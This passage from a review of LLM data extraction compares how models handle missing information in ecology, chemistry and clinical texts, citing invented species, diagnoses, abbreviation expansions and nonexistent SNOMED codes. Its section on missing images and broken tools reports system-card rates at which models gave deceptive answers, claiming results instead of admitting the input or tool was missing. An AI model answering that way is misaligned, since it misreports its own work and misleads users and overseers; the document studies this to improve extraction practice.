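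Of the 500 paragraphs, 353 described no interaction, and the annotator saw no clear case in which the workflow had reported one from them. The 27 errors therefore seem to have come from the 147 paragraphs that did describe interactions. This fits the earlier evidence that models handle missing values better when a document contains nothing resembling an answer. The true error rate for paragraphs without interactions could still be about 0.8%, which could mean false interactions from some 3,000 paragraphs in the full collection.

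This result also measures the whole workflow, after filtering. Keck and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o alone invented interactions in those paragraphs, but they say the matching step was necessary to remove many false positives.

### What the matching step removed

Keck and colleagues tested the matching program on 1,000 names that GPT-4o had returned. It matched 593, and 98.3% of those matches were correct. The other 407 failed for these reasons:

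| Reason | Example | Share of unmatched names |
|---|---|---|
| Not an organism | Glucan | 63.1% |
| Ambiguous or very broad name | Algal grazer populations | 12.3% |
| Extra words around the name | Small bullfrog tadpoles | 7.9% |
| Unrecognised common name or Latin-derived noun | Coleopteran | 5.4% |
| Spelling error in the paper | Chenolibia testudinaria | 5.4% |
| Gap in the database | Neobiscutum | 3.9% |
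| Unclear | | 2.0% |

The first row represents about 257 names, so roughly a quarter of the names that GPT-4o returned as organisms were genes, environments, biological processes and the like. Many of these terms probably appeared in the paragraphs, in which case the model had put real text in the wrong field. The matching step removed them, but it also removed about 140 names that did refer to living things, which may account for some of the missing 30% of interactions.

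The researchers removed another kind of error separately. GPT-4o returned 4,272 interactions that exactly matched the one worked example in the prompt, and the researchers concluded that the model had probably copied them. These records made up 0.7% of its raw output.

If the example named real species, the NCBI lookup would have accepted the copies, because the species would be in the database. Deleting exact matches works, but it can miss altered copies or delete a genuine report of the same interaction. An example with invented species names should avoid both problems, since the names would not appear in any paper or database.

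Keck and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have drawn on information from its pretraining despite the instruction. They consider this most plausible for common, widely documented interactions. It did not inflate the measured precision, because the annotator counted an interaction as correct only if the paragraph supported it. But nobody checked most of the other paragraphs, and an interaction between two real species would pass the NCBI step as easily if it came from pretraining as if it came from the paragraph.

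### Ranks assigned by the model

*Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research* (July 2025), the paper on organisms that engineers imitate, relied instead on the memory of GPT-4o (August 2024 version). The prompt for assigning ranks instructed the model to give the most widely accepted and up-to-date taxonomy, and to write "NA" where several classifications were possible. Blanks mattered because only 22.6% of the 31,776 organisms in the results were specific enough to have a species.

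The study's first author checked the taxonomic ranks in 100 entries against GBIF and other databases, and the ranks scored an average of 0.951 out of 1. A similar check of the first step, identifying the organism, gave 0.959. Both scores are just above the researchers' minimum of 0.95, but with samples of only 100, the true values could easily be below it.

The researchers then used a program to flag any group that GPT-4o had placed in two different higher groups. For example, GPT-4o had put the goby family in Gobiiformes in some records and Perciformes in others. Asking for up-to-date taxonomy had therefore not produced a consistent classification. The researchers corrected these contradictions by hand and also reviewed every common name that occurred more than 40 times, checking about 60% of the records in all. Searching for contradictions was an easy way to find many errors, but it would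 miss an outdated order that the model used every time.

### Database first, model second

A database lookup gives the same classification every time, but it fails on names that the database does not contain, which is a serious problem with old texts. In *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna*, Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026) used GPT-4o to extract animal names from official descriptions of 64 districts in southern Germany, published between 1824 and 1886. They then looked up each name in a local copy of GBIF data. Only if the lookup failed, they gave a model the name and the surrounding text and asked for the modern scientific name.

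In the extraction step, GPT-4o had 92.6% recall and 95.3% precision when small spelling differences were allowed. Requiring exact matches lowered these figures to 82.8% and 84.2%. Much of the difference arose because the models tended to modernise old spellings and write out abbreviated names, which nobody had requested.

To test the second step, an expert tried to identify the animals in 300 cases but could not settle 27 of them, or 9%. Teich and colleagues excluded these from their accuracy figures. For every 100 of the remaining names, their results work out as follows:

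| Method | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | 56 | 5 | 39 |
| Database, then Gemma 2 | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Database, then GPT-4o | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Database, then Llama 3.1 | 83 | 17 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 filled 39 blanks, about 27 of them correctly and 12 incorrectly. Its accuracy was about 69% on the names it received, compared with 92% for the database on the names it could match. By the scoring rule in the second section, using the model is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong name is less than about twice the credit for a right one. Teich and colleagues published the results both with and without the model's additions, so users can choose.

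The 83% accuracy excludes 27 cases in which the expert could not settle on a name and a blank might have been the best answer. The models always proposed a name, even in these cases. Counting all 27 as errors would lower the accuracy to about 76%. If the full dataset of 6,733 entries has the same share of unsettled cases, around 600 entries contain an identification that an expert could not confirm.

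The wrong answers were often close. In one case, the model gave the greylag goose instead of the bean goose, which belongs to the same genus. Llama 3.1 got the order right in 98.1% of cases, the family in 92.5% and the genus in 88.9%, so even when the species was wrong, the family was often right. Accuracy was 88% for mammals but only 48% for insects, though the test included just 23 insects.

### Values from a neighbouring trait

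Models seem to invent values less often when a text describes one species in detail and the schema asks about its physical traits. Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr (2025), in *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, had GPT-4o extract 51 traits from 1,121 descriptions of plants in the daisy family. They instructed it to use "null" for missing information. They compared the results for 109 descriptions with the original text.

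Only 7 of the 2,921 filled cells (0.2%) contained invented values. Four were answers to yes-or-no questions and three were colours; none was a measurement. A much more common error was entering information about a different trait, which occurred in 107 cells (3.7%), often through confusion between two kinds of bract, the small leaves around a flower head. Of the 2,638 empty cells, 32 (1.2%) were omissions.

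A second run raises doubts about these low rates. Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr repeated the extraction with the same prompt and descriptions, and 533 cells had a value in only one of the two runs. Their totals imply that the second run filled 263 cells that the first had left blank. Because the check of the first run found only 32 omissions, more than 200 of the new values presumably had no support in the text.

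Some of these may be borderline. If a description never mentions wings on the fruit, for example, a botanist might accept either "no" or null. The researchers did not report a full accuracy check of the second run, so the number of real errors is unknown.

### Unstated steps in chemical procedures

Laboratory procedures can lead models to make a different kind of addition, because chemists leave out details that their readers can infer. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (Rathore, Ray and Kumar, 2025) tested six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, minerals that industry uses as catalysts. The models included GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. For each sentence, the models had to list the steps, such as "Add" or "Stir", with details such as temperature and duration. The prompts told them to include only steps that occurred in the sentence itself,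 and the expert annotators had deliberately excluded implicit information.

Rathore and colleagues report that the models often added implicit information anyway, and attribute this to the models' prior knowledge of typical procedures. In their example, a model filled in a detail of a step. The source sentence described samples dispersed in a solution "and then stirred", and the model entered "then" as a duration, although the word gives no length of time. From the same sentence, a model also extracted a step called "Disperse", which was not one of the 16 permitted types. Constrained decoding with an enum would have prevented the second error, but not the first.

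That sentence could also lead a model to record an extra step, because it begins with "The calcined samples" and calcining, or heating to a high temperature, is one of the permitted steps. The chemists had calcined the samples earlier, so the correct record for this sentence does not include calcining. One of the prompts used this sentence to warn the models against the mistake.

The study does not count how often models added implicit information, but its precision and recall give some indication. With the basic prompt, GPT-5-mini had a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 52.5% when identifying types of detail, which suggests it returned about 1.6 details for every one in the reference. The other five models also had higher recall than precision. Mislabeling, such as confusing "material" with "solvent", cannot explain the surplus because it changes a detail's type without adding another.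 The surplus could include pure inventions as well as reasonable inferences.

Having the models review their own output raised GPT-5-mini's precision to 61.2% but slightly lowered Claude Haiku's. The review prompt included instructions to look for missed events and "all possible arguments" as well as mistakes, so it may have encouraged further additions.

### Questions that a paper does not answer

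In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models recognise that information is absent. In January 2024, they asked GPT-4 Turbo and Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting data from research papers, 11 questions about each of 33 papers on fisheries managed by Pacific island communities. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to indicate when it found no relevant information. Human reviewers had found no answer for 26% of the 363 combinations of paper and question.

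| System | Answered where humans found nothing | Blank where humans found an answer | Share of unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, one run | 15% | 21% | About 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three runs combined | 19% | 15% | About 73% |
| Elicit | 27% | Near 0% | Nearly all |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all 363 combinations, and the last is a share of the 26% without an answer. Cohen's kappa was below 0.10 for all three systems, so they agreed with the reviewers on whether an answer existed little more often than chance. The reviewers had found an answer in about two-thirds of the cases that a single run of GPT-4 Turbo left blank, so a blank was a poor sign that information was missing. Combining three runs recovered some of the missed answers but produced more unsupported ones.

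The systems supplied quotations with their answers, and nearly all of these were real. A program could not find 29 of them in the papers, but a manual check found all but one of those. Spillias and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as close to zero, which is true of the quotations, but a real quotation does not always support the answer. One question was how a community in Solomon Islands monitored its fishery. The human reviewer found no answer in the paper, but Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images, which appear to be the researchers' own methods.

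Some of the models' apparent errors were human omissions. The researchers rechecked 56 doubtful cases and found the model's answer appropriate in 28, often with more detail than the human answer. The model had clearly misread the question in 7 cases, and its answer was true but too general in the other 21. The evaluators had singled out these cases for review, so the proportions may not apply to the rest.

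The reviewers had also discarded 60 of the original 93 papers because they were off topic or could not be used to answer the questions, so an unscreened collection would probably contain more gaps. Newer models may detect those gaps much more reliably, as GPT-5.5 did with the product questions in EviBench.

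## Studies of clinical text: invented findings, expanded abbreviations and invalid codes

Scans of hospital records sometimes fail, leaving a model with a report that contains no text. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, in which they used GPT-3.5 to work out the tumour category, spread to nearby lymph nodes, overall stage and cell type from lung-cancer pathology reports. Of the 927 test reports, 153 were nearly empty, badly scanned or missing their report forms.

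On the other 774 reports, the model's average accuracy was 89%. This figure excludes every item for which the model or the reference record gave an answer such as "unknown", so it doesn't show how well the model handled gaps. The researchers examined the unusable reports separately. When a report was blank, the prompt contained only the instructions, and GPT-3.5 usually invented a case. With the randomness in its output turned off, the invented case was the same each time. For 15 reports with missing forms, the model answered "unknown" for only 5 and gave the invented case for the other 10.

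GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and 15 reports is a small sample. The repetition is still useful to know about because identical records for different patients are easy to search for.

### Missing images and broken tools

Most of the recent tests of missing input remove an image rather than text. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools that the model needed, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not do the task. To measure the effect, the company removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. In another test, the model needed to look something up, but its web-browsing tool returned only errors.

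OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated both tests on later models and split the chart questions by how strictly they fixed the output format. A strict question might say "Only output an integer". The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, for the versions of each model that reason before answering:

| Model | Images removed | Browsing tool broken |
|---|---|---|
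| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% strict, 34.1% lenient | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% strict, 54% lenient | 9.1% |

The first two rows may not be directly comparable with the others, because the earlier test did not separate strict from lenient questions. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to the model prioritizing the format instruction over abstaining. The results support this, since GPT-5.2's rate was about 35 percentage points higher with the strict format than with the lenient one. But format can't fully explain the high rate, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1's rate was the same in both formats, so the effect varies between models, as it did in PhantomFill.

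The three newer models did much better on the broken browser, which is a closer match for a text document that fails to load. But an error message is a visible sign that something is missing, like the placeholders in AbsenceBench, and a blank report has no such sign.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without attaching the images. Across 20 subjects, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that are common in tests of image understanding raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

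Some of these answers were correct. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with every image removed. A high score on answerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has used its input.

### A diagnosis without an image

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a set-up much closer to extraction. The prompt stated that one image was attached, although none was, and asked for a diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole. The answer had to be JSON, with a diagnosis field that could hold null. Most prompts also described the patient by age, sex and race, which gave 36 combinations of image type and patient. Each model answered each combination 100 times.

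GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 8, never in more than 3 of the 100 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 6. In one extreme case, it named melanoma in 94 of 100 trials when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole". It returned null in every trial when the patient description was removed or when "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole". A test with only one wording could have made the model look either very safe or very unsafe.

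Of the 94 melanoma records, 62 had a disease in the diagnosis field even though the reasoning field described the image as missing. Software reading the diagnosis field would store a melanoma, even though a person reading the reasoning would count the record as a refusal. Field order may have contributed, since Vohra lists the diagnosis before the reasoning, and the mode that forces a fixed format also turned off reasoning before the answer.

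Vohra suggests a rule that makes the diagnosis null whenever the model marks the image as absent. That rule would have changed nothing here, because Claude entered "true" in the schema's field for whether an image was present in all 100 records for this patient. Ordinary software can check this more reliably by counting the attachments, or the characters in a report, before it calls the model.

These results also provide some of the evidence on prior knowledge that was missing earlier. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in Black Americans, in 77% of trials where the missing image was a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man. It diagnosed multiple sclerosis in 72% of trials where the missing image was a brain scan of a white woman of the same age. Without an image, the model gave diagnoses that medical texts associate with such patients.

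Invented findings do not simply follow what is most common among patients. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but more answers named a disease, including heart attacks and cancers that would need urgent action.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training data never lack the image that a question refers to, so training never teaches a model what to do without one. The paper supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would usually accompany such a question:

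P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

The sum runs over possible images. Images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the last term gives more weight to disease. If the same holds for text, a model given a blank pathology report should tend to describe a textbook cancer rather than healthy tissue.

Newer models have not clearly reduced the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.4 asks for context much less than GPT-5.2 does in health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

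### One abbreviation, several meanings

An abbreviation is a smaller gap, since the text contains part of the value. Expanding "B. terrestris" only changes the form of a name, but expanding a clinical abbreviation often means choosing between different diseases. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. It can also stand for morphine sulfate or mental status. A model expands it in roughly these steps:

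1. It finds the short form in the text.
2. It gives each possible long form a probability, based on how often writers use it.
3. It adjusts these probabilities for the surrounding words.
4. It writes one long form. The record shows neither the alternatives nor how close the choice was.

Imagine that "MS" appears in a list of past illnesses, which rules out morphine and mental status. In this hospital's notes, 70% of such entries mean multiple sclerosis and 30% mean mitral stenosis. If the note also mentions a heart murmur that is 20 times as common with mitral stenosis, the probability of mitral stenosis becomes

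(0.3 × 20) / (0.3 × 20 + 0.7) ≈ 0.90

| Rest of the note | Multiple sclerosis | Mitral stenosis | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murmur, 20 times as common with mitral stenosis | 10% | 90% | Mitral stenosis |
| Inflamed optic nerve, 20 times as common with multiple sclerosis | 98% | 2% | Multiple sclerosis |
| High blood pressure, equally common with both | 70% | 30% | Multiple sclerosis |

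Expanding "MS" is a reasonable normalisation if the note also mentions the murmur or the inflamed nerve. If the only other clue is high blood pressure, the expansion is an over-inference that will be wrong three times in ten, and the entry will look the same as one the note supports. Keeping "MS" as written and putting the expansion in a separate nullable field is safer, as with species names. Vohra's results suggest that a model may also use the patient's age and sex to decide what an unclear "MS" means.

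*ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) measured how accurately four versions of Meta's Llama model expand abbreviations in hospital discharge summaries. All four detected abbreviations well. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, found 90.5% of them, and the smallest, with 1 billion, found 84.5%. But the largest correctly expanded only 60.8% of all the abbreviations, or about two-thirds of those it found, and the smallest only 18.8%.

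These figures count only exact matches with the reference. Accepting close spellings raised them by up to 4 points, but the scoring still rejected some reasonable answers, such as "dead" for "deceased". The largest model also made more serious errors. It expanded "vma" as "visual motor assessment" instead of vanillylmandelic acid, a substance that laboratories measure in urine, and "opa", which refers to a device that keeps a patient's airway open, as "office of personnel administration".

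The test does not show what models do when the context leaves an abbreviation's meaning unclear. It replaces full terms in real summaries with abbreviations and treats the original term as the only correct answer, even if a reader could not work it out. Leaving an unclear abbreviation unexpanded therefore always counts as a failure. The Llama models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

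### When expansion helps

Le and colleagues expanded abbreviations anyway because they wanted to improve software that assigns billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. In a set of summaries where experts had marked the evidence for each code, 22% of the marked passages contained an abbreviation. Software trained mostly on "urinary tract infection" may miss "uti".

The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each training summary with the abbreviations spelled out. They then trained a much smaller coding model on both versions, with a penalty whenever its predictions for the two versions differed. The table shows F1 scores for the same coding model with and without their method:

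| Codes tested | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| 50 common codes | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| All 8,922 codes | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| 50 rare codes | 31.4% | 48.1% |

The gain is small except for rare codes, where the test had only 142 summaries and used a different starting model from the other two rows. Training for consistent predictions also contributed to the gain. On the common codes, it helped more by itself than expansion did, and combining the two worked best. Bad expansions from the 1-billion-parameter model made coding worse than no expansion.

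Expansions that are wrong about 40% of the time can still be useful because the coding model also sees the original text. Le and colleagues suggest that many of the errors involve terms unrelated to any billing code. The expansions are also only an intermediate step, so an error such as "office of personnel administration" may slightly confuse the training but won't appear in a patient's record.

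Extraction lacks these protections, because the expansion itself becomes the value. Le and colleagues told the model not to mention the abbreviations again, so their prompt would be a poor choice for extraction. They also sent the model one section of each summary at a time, so a murmur recorded under "physical examination" could not have helped it interpret "MS" under "past medical history".

### Codes that do not exist

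Many clinical projects want a code for each finding as well as its name. SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary that gives each disease, procedure and body part a number. Assigning those numbers to phrases in a note is a form of entity linking. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested how often models return numbers that don't exist. They used a collection of 272 discharge summaries, of which 68 formed the test set, and ran three models in four set-ups:

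- **Terms and positions:** the model finds each medical term, gives its exact character positions and assigns a code.
- **Terms only:** the model finds each term and assigns a code, without counting characters.
- **Terms supplied:** the researchers mark the correct terms, and the model only assigns codes.
- **Retrieval:** the model finds each term, a search program suggests five codes from SNOMED CT, and the model chooses one.

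In each cell, the first figure is the share of all returned codes that did not exist in the current US edition, and the second is the share of distinct codes:

| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Terms only | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Terms supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
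| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The second figure is higher because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. For example, if a model returns 90 real codes, only 20 of them distinct, and 10 invented codes, all different, the invented codes make up 10% of the total but 33% of the distinct codes (10 of 30). The first figure better indicates how many entries in a database will have invented codes, while the second matters more to someone compiling a list of the conditions that occur in a hospital.

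Born and colleagues conclude that giving models the correct terms makes them more prone to invent codes. This held for all three models compared with having them find only the terms. Compared with having them find both terms and positions, it held only for GPT-5.2, while the two Claude models invented a smaller share of distinct codes when given the terms.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. A model that finds its own terms can skip one whose code it doesn't know. When the researchers supplied the terms, their prompt required a numeric code for each one and offered no null marker. In the prompt for terms and positions, they did include a null marker, telling models to enter nine zeros if they were uncertain or could not find a code, but the models still invented 12% to 19% of their codes.

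Models invented the most codes for short blood-test abbreviations. MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, all measurements of red blood cells, ranked near the top for most models and set-ups without retrieval. The Claude models tended to return outdated codes or numbers that only looked like SNOMED codes. GPT-5.2 often gave codes from LOINC, a separate coding system for laboratory tests. For MCV, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code and sometimes the one for tumour size. In each set-up without retrieval, at least half of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes had a valid code in the reference data.

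Invented codes are fairly easy to detect, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is calculated from the others and models nearly always get it wrong. Real codes with the wrong meaning are harder to catch and were more common. For every 100 terms that the researchers supplied, the results work out as follows:

| Model | Code does not exist | Real code, but not the reference code | Reference code |
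|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 56 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 41 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 42 | 39 |

The last two columns should be read with caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to re-annotate the summaries. The system then scored an F1 of 90% against the new annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their product. In one example, "Creat" in a list of blood results was originally coded as a creatinine measurement, but the new annotations code it as a creatinine measurement in serum, the liquid part of blood. A model that returned the original code would now be marked wrong. The counts of non-existent codes do not have this weakness, because anyone can look up whether a code exists.

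Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes: each Claude model produced one and GPT-5.2 produced none. But precision was only 16% to 20% and recall 23% to 25%. The search program compared each term with full SNOMED names and ignored the rest of the note, a method that probably works badly for an abbreviation like "MCH". If the right code is not among the five suggestions, the model can only pick a wrong one or enter the null marker.

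Retrieval may do less harm than these figures suggest. When models only found terms, precision was about 70% and recall 32% to 55%, which makes retrieval look very harmful. But GPT-5.2 had a reported recall of 45% in that set-up, although it coded only 30% of terms correctly when it was given all of them, so the two measures are unlikely to be counting the same thing. The study's other measure checks how far the model and the reference assign the same code to the same characters. On that measure, retrieval improved all three models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 9.0% to 14.6%.

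### Filling in case report forms

Clinical trials collect their data on case report forms, which staff often fill in by hand from patients' notes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in a 61-field form for each of 100 men with prostate cancer from notes in German. The prompt gave a default value for each field, to use when the note did not contain the information. The model answered five times, and the most frequent answer went into the form.

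The researchers used 90 patients to develop the prompts and 10 to test them. They compared the results with the existing trial database, where a field could hold a specific value, hold a default such as "Unknown" or be unfilled:

| Database | Model | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| Value | Different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Value | Default | 1.5% | 2.0% |
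| Default | Default | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Default | Value | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Unfilled | Value | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The reported match rates of 83.6% and 83.8% count both matching values and matching defaults. Where the database had a value, the model returned the same one about 88% of the time in both groups and rarely left it out. Where the test database had a default, the model entered a value in 12 of 31 fields (39%). Defaults were rare, so these errors barely affected the overall rate. The same model could score much worse on a form where most fields had no answer.

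The categories also don't cover fields that staff left unfilled and for which the model returned the default, so the results can't show how often the model correctly left such fields unfilled.

Clinical notes can contain information that staff left out of a structured field. Nachbar and colleagues checked 24 patients for whom staff had entered no date for the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient manages everyday activities. The notes contained the date for 23. The researchers credit the model with finding these dates, but their table shows that it gave the right date for only 14 patients. It gave a wrong date for 8, and for one patient it invented a date that the notes did not contain.

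For the remaining patient, it entered 1 January 1901, apparently the default for dates. This is a risky null marker because software will accept it as a real date and may calculate that the patient waited 120 years for treatment.

A medical physicist had checked and corrected the reference data for the test group, changing about 7.5% of the values, so the fields that the model wrongly filled there are better evidence of real errors. The researchers attribute most of these errors to confusion between the cancer stage that doctors estimate before surgery and the stage that a pathologist determines from the removed tissue. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did not help. Its match rate on the test group was 80%, and it filled more of the fields that staff had left empty.

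### "No fever" and no mention of fever

Clinical forms often ask whether a patient has a symptom, and a note can leave that question open in ways that look alike to software:

| Text in the note | Correct entry for "fever" |
|---|---|
| "Temp 39.2, febrile overnight" | Yes |
| "No fever or chills" | No |
| Nothing about fever or temperature | Not documented |
| "Return to hospital if you develop a fever" | Not documented |

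"No fever" is a finding because someone asked the patient or took a temperature, and a doctor can use the result as evidence against an infection. If the note doesn't mention fever, the patient may have had none, nobody may have checked, or the result may be in another document. The discharge instruction can mislead both models and simple text searches because it contains the word "fever" without describing the patient's condition.

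Merging these entries can change the result of a study. Suppose that out of 200 summaries, 40 report a fever, 60 rule it out and 100 don't mention it. If a model enters "no" for the last group, 20% of patients appear to have had a fever. Leaving that group out gives 40%. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of those 100 patients had a fever.

The opposite mistake, dropping a finding that the text states, is also harmful. If a model enters null for "no fever", the record looks the same as if nobody had checked the patient for fever.

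A SNOMED code for a symptom does not by itself show whether the patient had it. In the re-annotated summaries that Born and colleagues used, Emtelligent's system attached the code for vomiting to the words "no vomiting". Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used as a filter, removed the code because it contradicted the text. They considered the removal overzealous, since their annotation guidelines allow codes for negated findings. Coding negated findings works for marking which topics a note covers, but anyone who exports the codes as a list of symptoms needs a separate field for negation, or the list will include vomiting for this patient.

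In some hospitals, staff write down only abnormal findings, so a note that doesn't mention fever may be good evidence that the patient had none. A researcher who knows this can change "not documented" to "no" after extraction, for the fields where the custom applies. But once a database holds "no" both for patients documented as having no fever and for patients whose notes don't mention it, the only way to separate the two groups is to read the notes again.

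## Prompt comparisons: explicit-only rules, null markers and examples

A prompt can distinguish "no fever" from no mention of fever only if it specifies what the model should enter in each case. "Do not infer anything" is too vague, because it does not specify whether the model may expand "B. terrestris" to "Bombus terrestris", or what to enter when a note gives the month but not the year. To work, an explicit-only rule has to define what counts as stated, which normalisations are allowed, how to treat partial or ambiguous information, which null marker to return, and which fields are exceptions.

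### What counts as stated

The strictest standard is to accept only the source's own words. The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research literature, instructs the model to return text that "explicitly addresses the question" and not to paraphrase it.

*VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, is more lenient. It accepts a claim if a careful reader would naturally infer it from the source without making assumptions or looking anything up. In an example from its prompt, a source that mentions only that John worked on several team projects does not justify the claim that he "highlights the importance of collaboration".

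Medical coding often needs an even looser standard. *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of how well models find medical concepts in hospital notes, has an "implicit" category for concepts that require clinical inference, such as anaemia when the note gives only a low haemoglobin level.

For the bumblebee note, the strictest standard allows "PCR positive for N. bombi". VeriTrail's standard would also allow "female" for the queens. "Infected" is closer to the anaemia example, because a biologist has to interpret the PCR result.

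Whether an entry counts as an error can depend on the standard used. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues had two models fill in 76 fields from Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels. The records gave a response limit of 65 g, or 65 times the acceleration of gravity, and mentioned emergency stops. One model, Qwen-plus, entered 65 g as the threshold for aborting the test in all five versions of the input. The researchers called this a plausible reading, but their rule allowed an abort threshold only if the records stated one as a number. The measurement files showed abort lines at 81.83 g and 129.69 g, so the inference was also false.

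Missing information can sometimes justify an answer. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gives models the same list of three paper titles from a fictional conference and asks whether the conference published a paper on another subject. The correct answer is "no" if the list comes from the master index of the proceedings, but "unknown" if the list is only partial. An extraction rule can make the same exception. When a survey report has a complete list of the parasites found, a parasite missing from the list can be recorded as "no". The bumblebee note isn't presented as complete, so it supports "yes" for *N. bombi* but no answer for other parasites.

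### A rule for the field note

An explicit-only rule for the six fields might read:

> Fill in the six fields using only the field note.
>
> 1. A value counts as stated if the note gives it, or if a careful reader would accept it from the note's wording alone. Do not use general knowledge, typical values or weak hints.
> 2. Write out abbreviated genus names. Keep the name the author used, even if a newer one exists.
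> 3. If the note gives only part of a value, or fits several values, enter null and copy the relevant words into "unresolved".
> 4. If the note gives no value, enter null. Never enter 0, a default or a guess. Return every field.
> 5. As exceptions to these rules, accept a named region as enough for "country" if it lies in only one country, and convert body mass to grams.

The table shows a plausible record without the rule and the record that the rule asks for. Neither is a model's actual output.

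| Field | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Bombus terrestris | Bombus terrestris |
| Pathogen | Vairimorpha bombi | Nosema bombi |
| Family | Apidae | null |
| Country | United Kingdom | null |
| Year | 2024 | null |
| Body mass | null | null |
| Unresolved | (no such field) | "site 4"; "in May" |

The "unresolved" field keeps clues to the country and date that a plain null would lose. The rule also removes a correct value, Apidae, which a database lookup can restore.

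Expanding "B." to "Bombus" requires outside knowledge, which the first instruction bans, so the second must explicitly allow it. Otherwise, a model that applies the first instruction strictly might leave the species blank. The schema must also allow null in all six fields.

### What each null marker records

Null shows that a value is absent but not why. Other markers can give the reason, though some are easy to misread:

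| Marker | What it tells a later user | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| null | The model returned the field without a value | Whether the source is silent, unclear or explicit that nobody recorded the value |
| Omitted key | The record has no such field | Whether the model looked for a value, skipped the field or ran out of space |
| Empty list | The model returned no items | Whether the source rules out any items or does not mention them |
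| "Not reported" | The source gives no value | Whether a value exists elsewhere |
| "Not applicable" | The question does not arise, as with a queen's mass in a survey that caught no queens | Whether the model judged this correctly |
| "Unclear" | The source has relevant text that does not settle the value | Which readings are possible, unless another field records them |

An omitted key is the least informative of these because a later user cannot tell whether the field did not apply or the model missed it. This is true even if a project reserves omission for fields that do not apply, as dottxt suggests. Returning every key at least shows that the model did not skip any. The *ACL-Verbatim* prompt applies this to documents by requiring an empty list beside the name of each document that contains nothing relevant.

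Empty lists are ambiguous when zero can be a real result. If a record gives "parasites" as an empty list, the researchers may have tested the bees and found none, or may never have tested them. A separate field recording whether the bees were tested would distinguish the two cases.

Text markers have a practical drawback. "Not reported" cannot go in a field that accepts only numbers, and models may write it in several ways, such as "NR" or "none given". A common solution is to keep null in the value field and add a second field for the reason, with a short list of permitted reasons:

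```json
{
  "body_mass_g": null,
  "body_mass_status": "stated_as_missing",
  "country": null,
  "country_status": "unclear"
}
```

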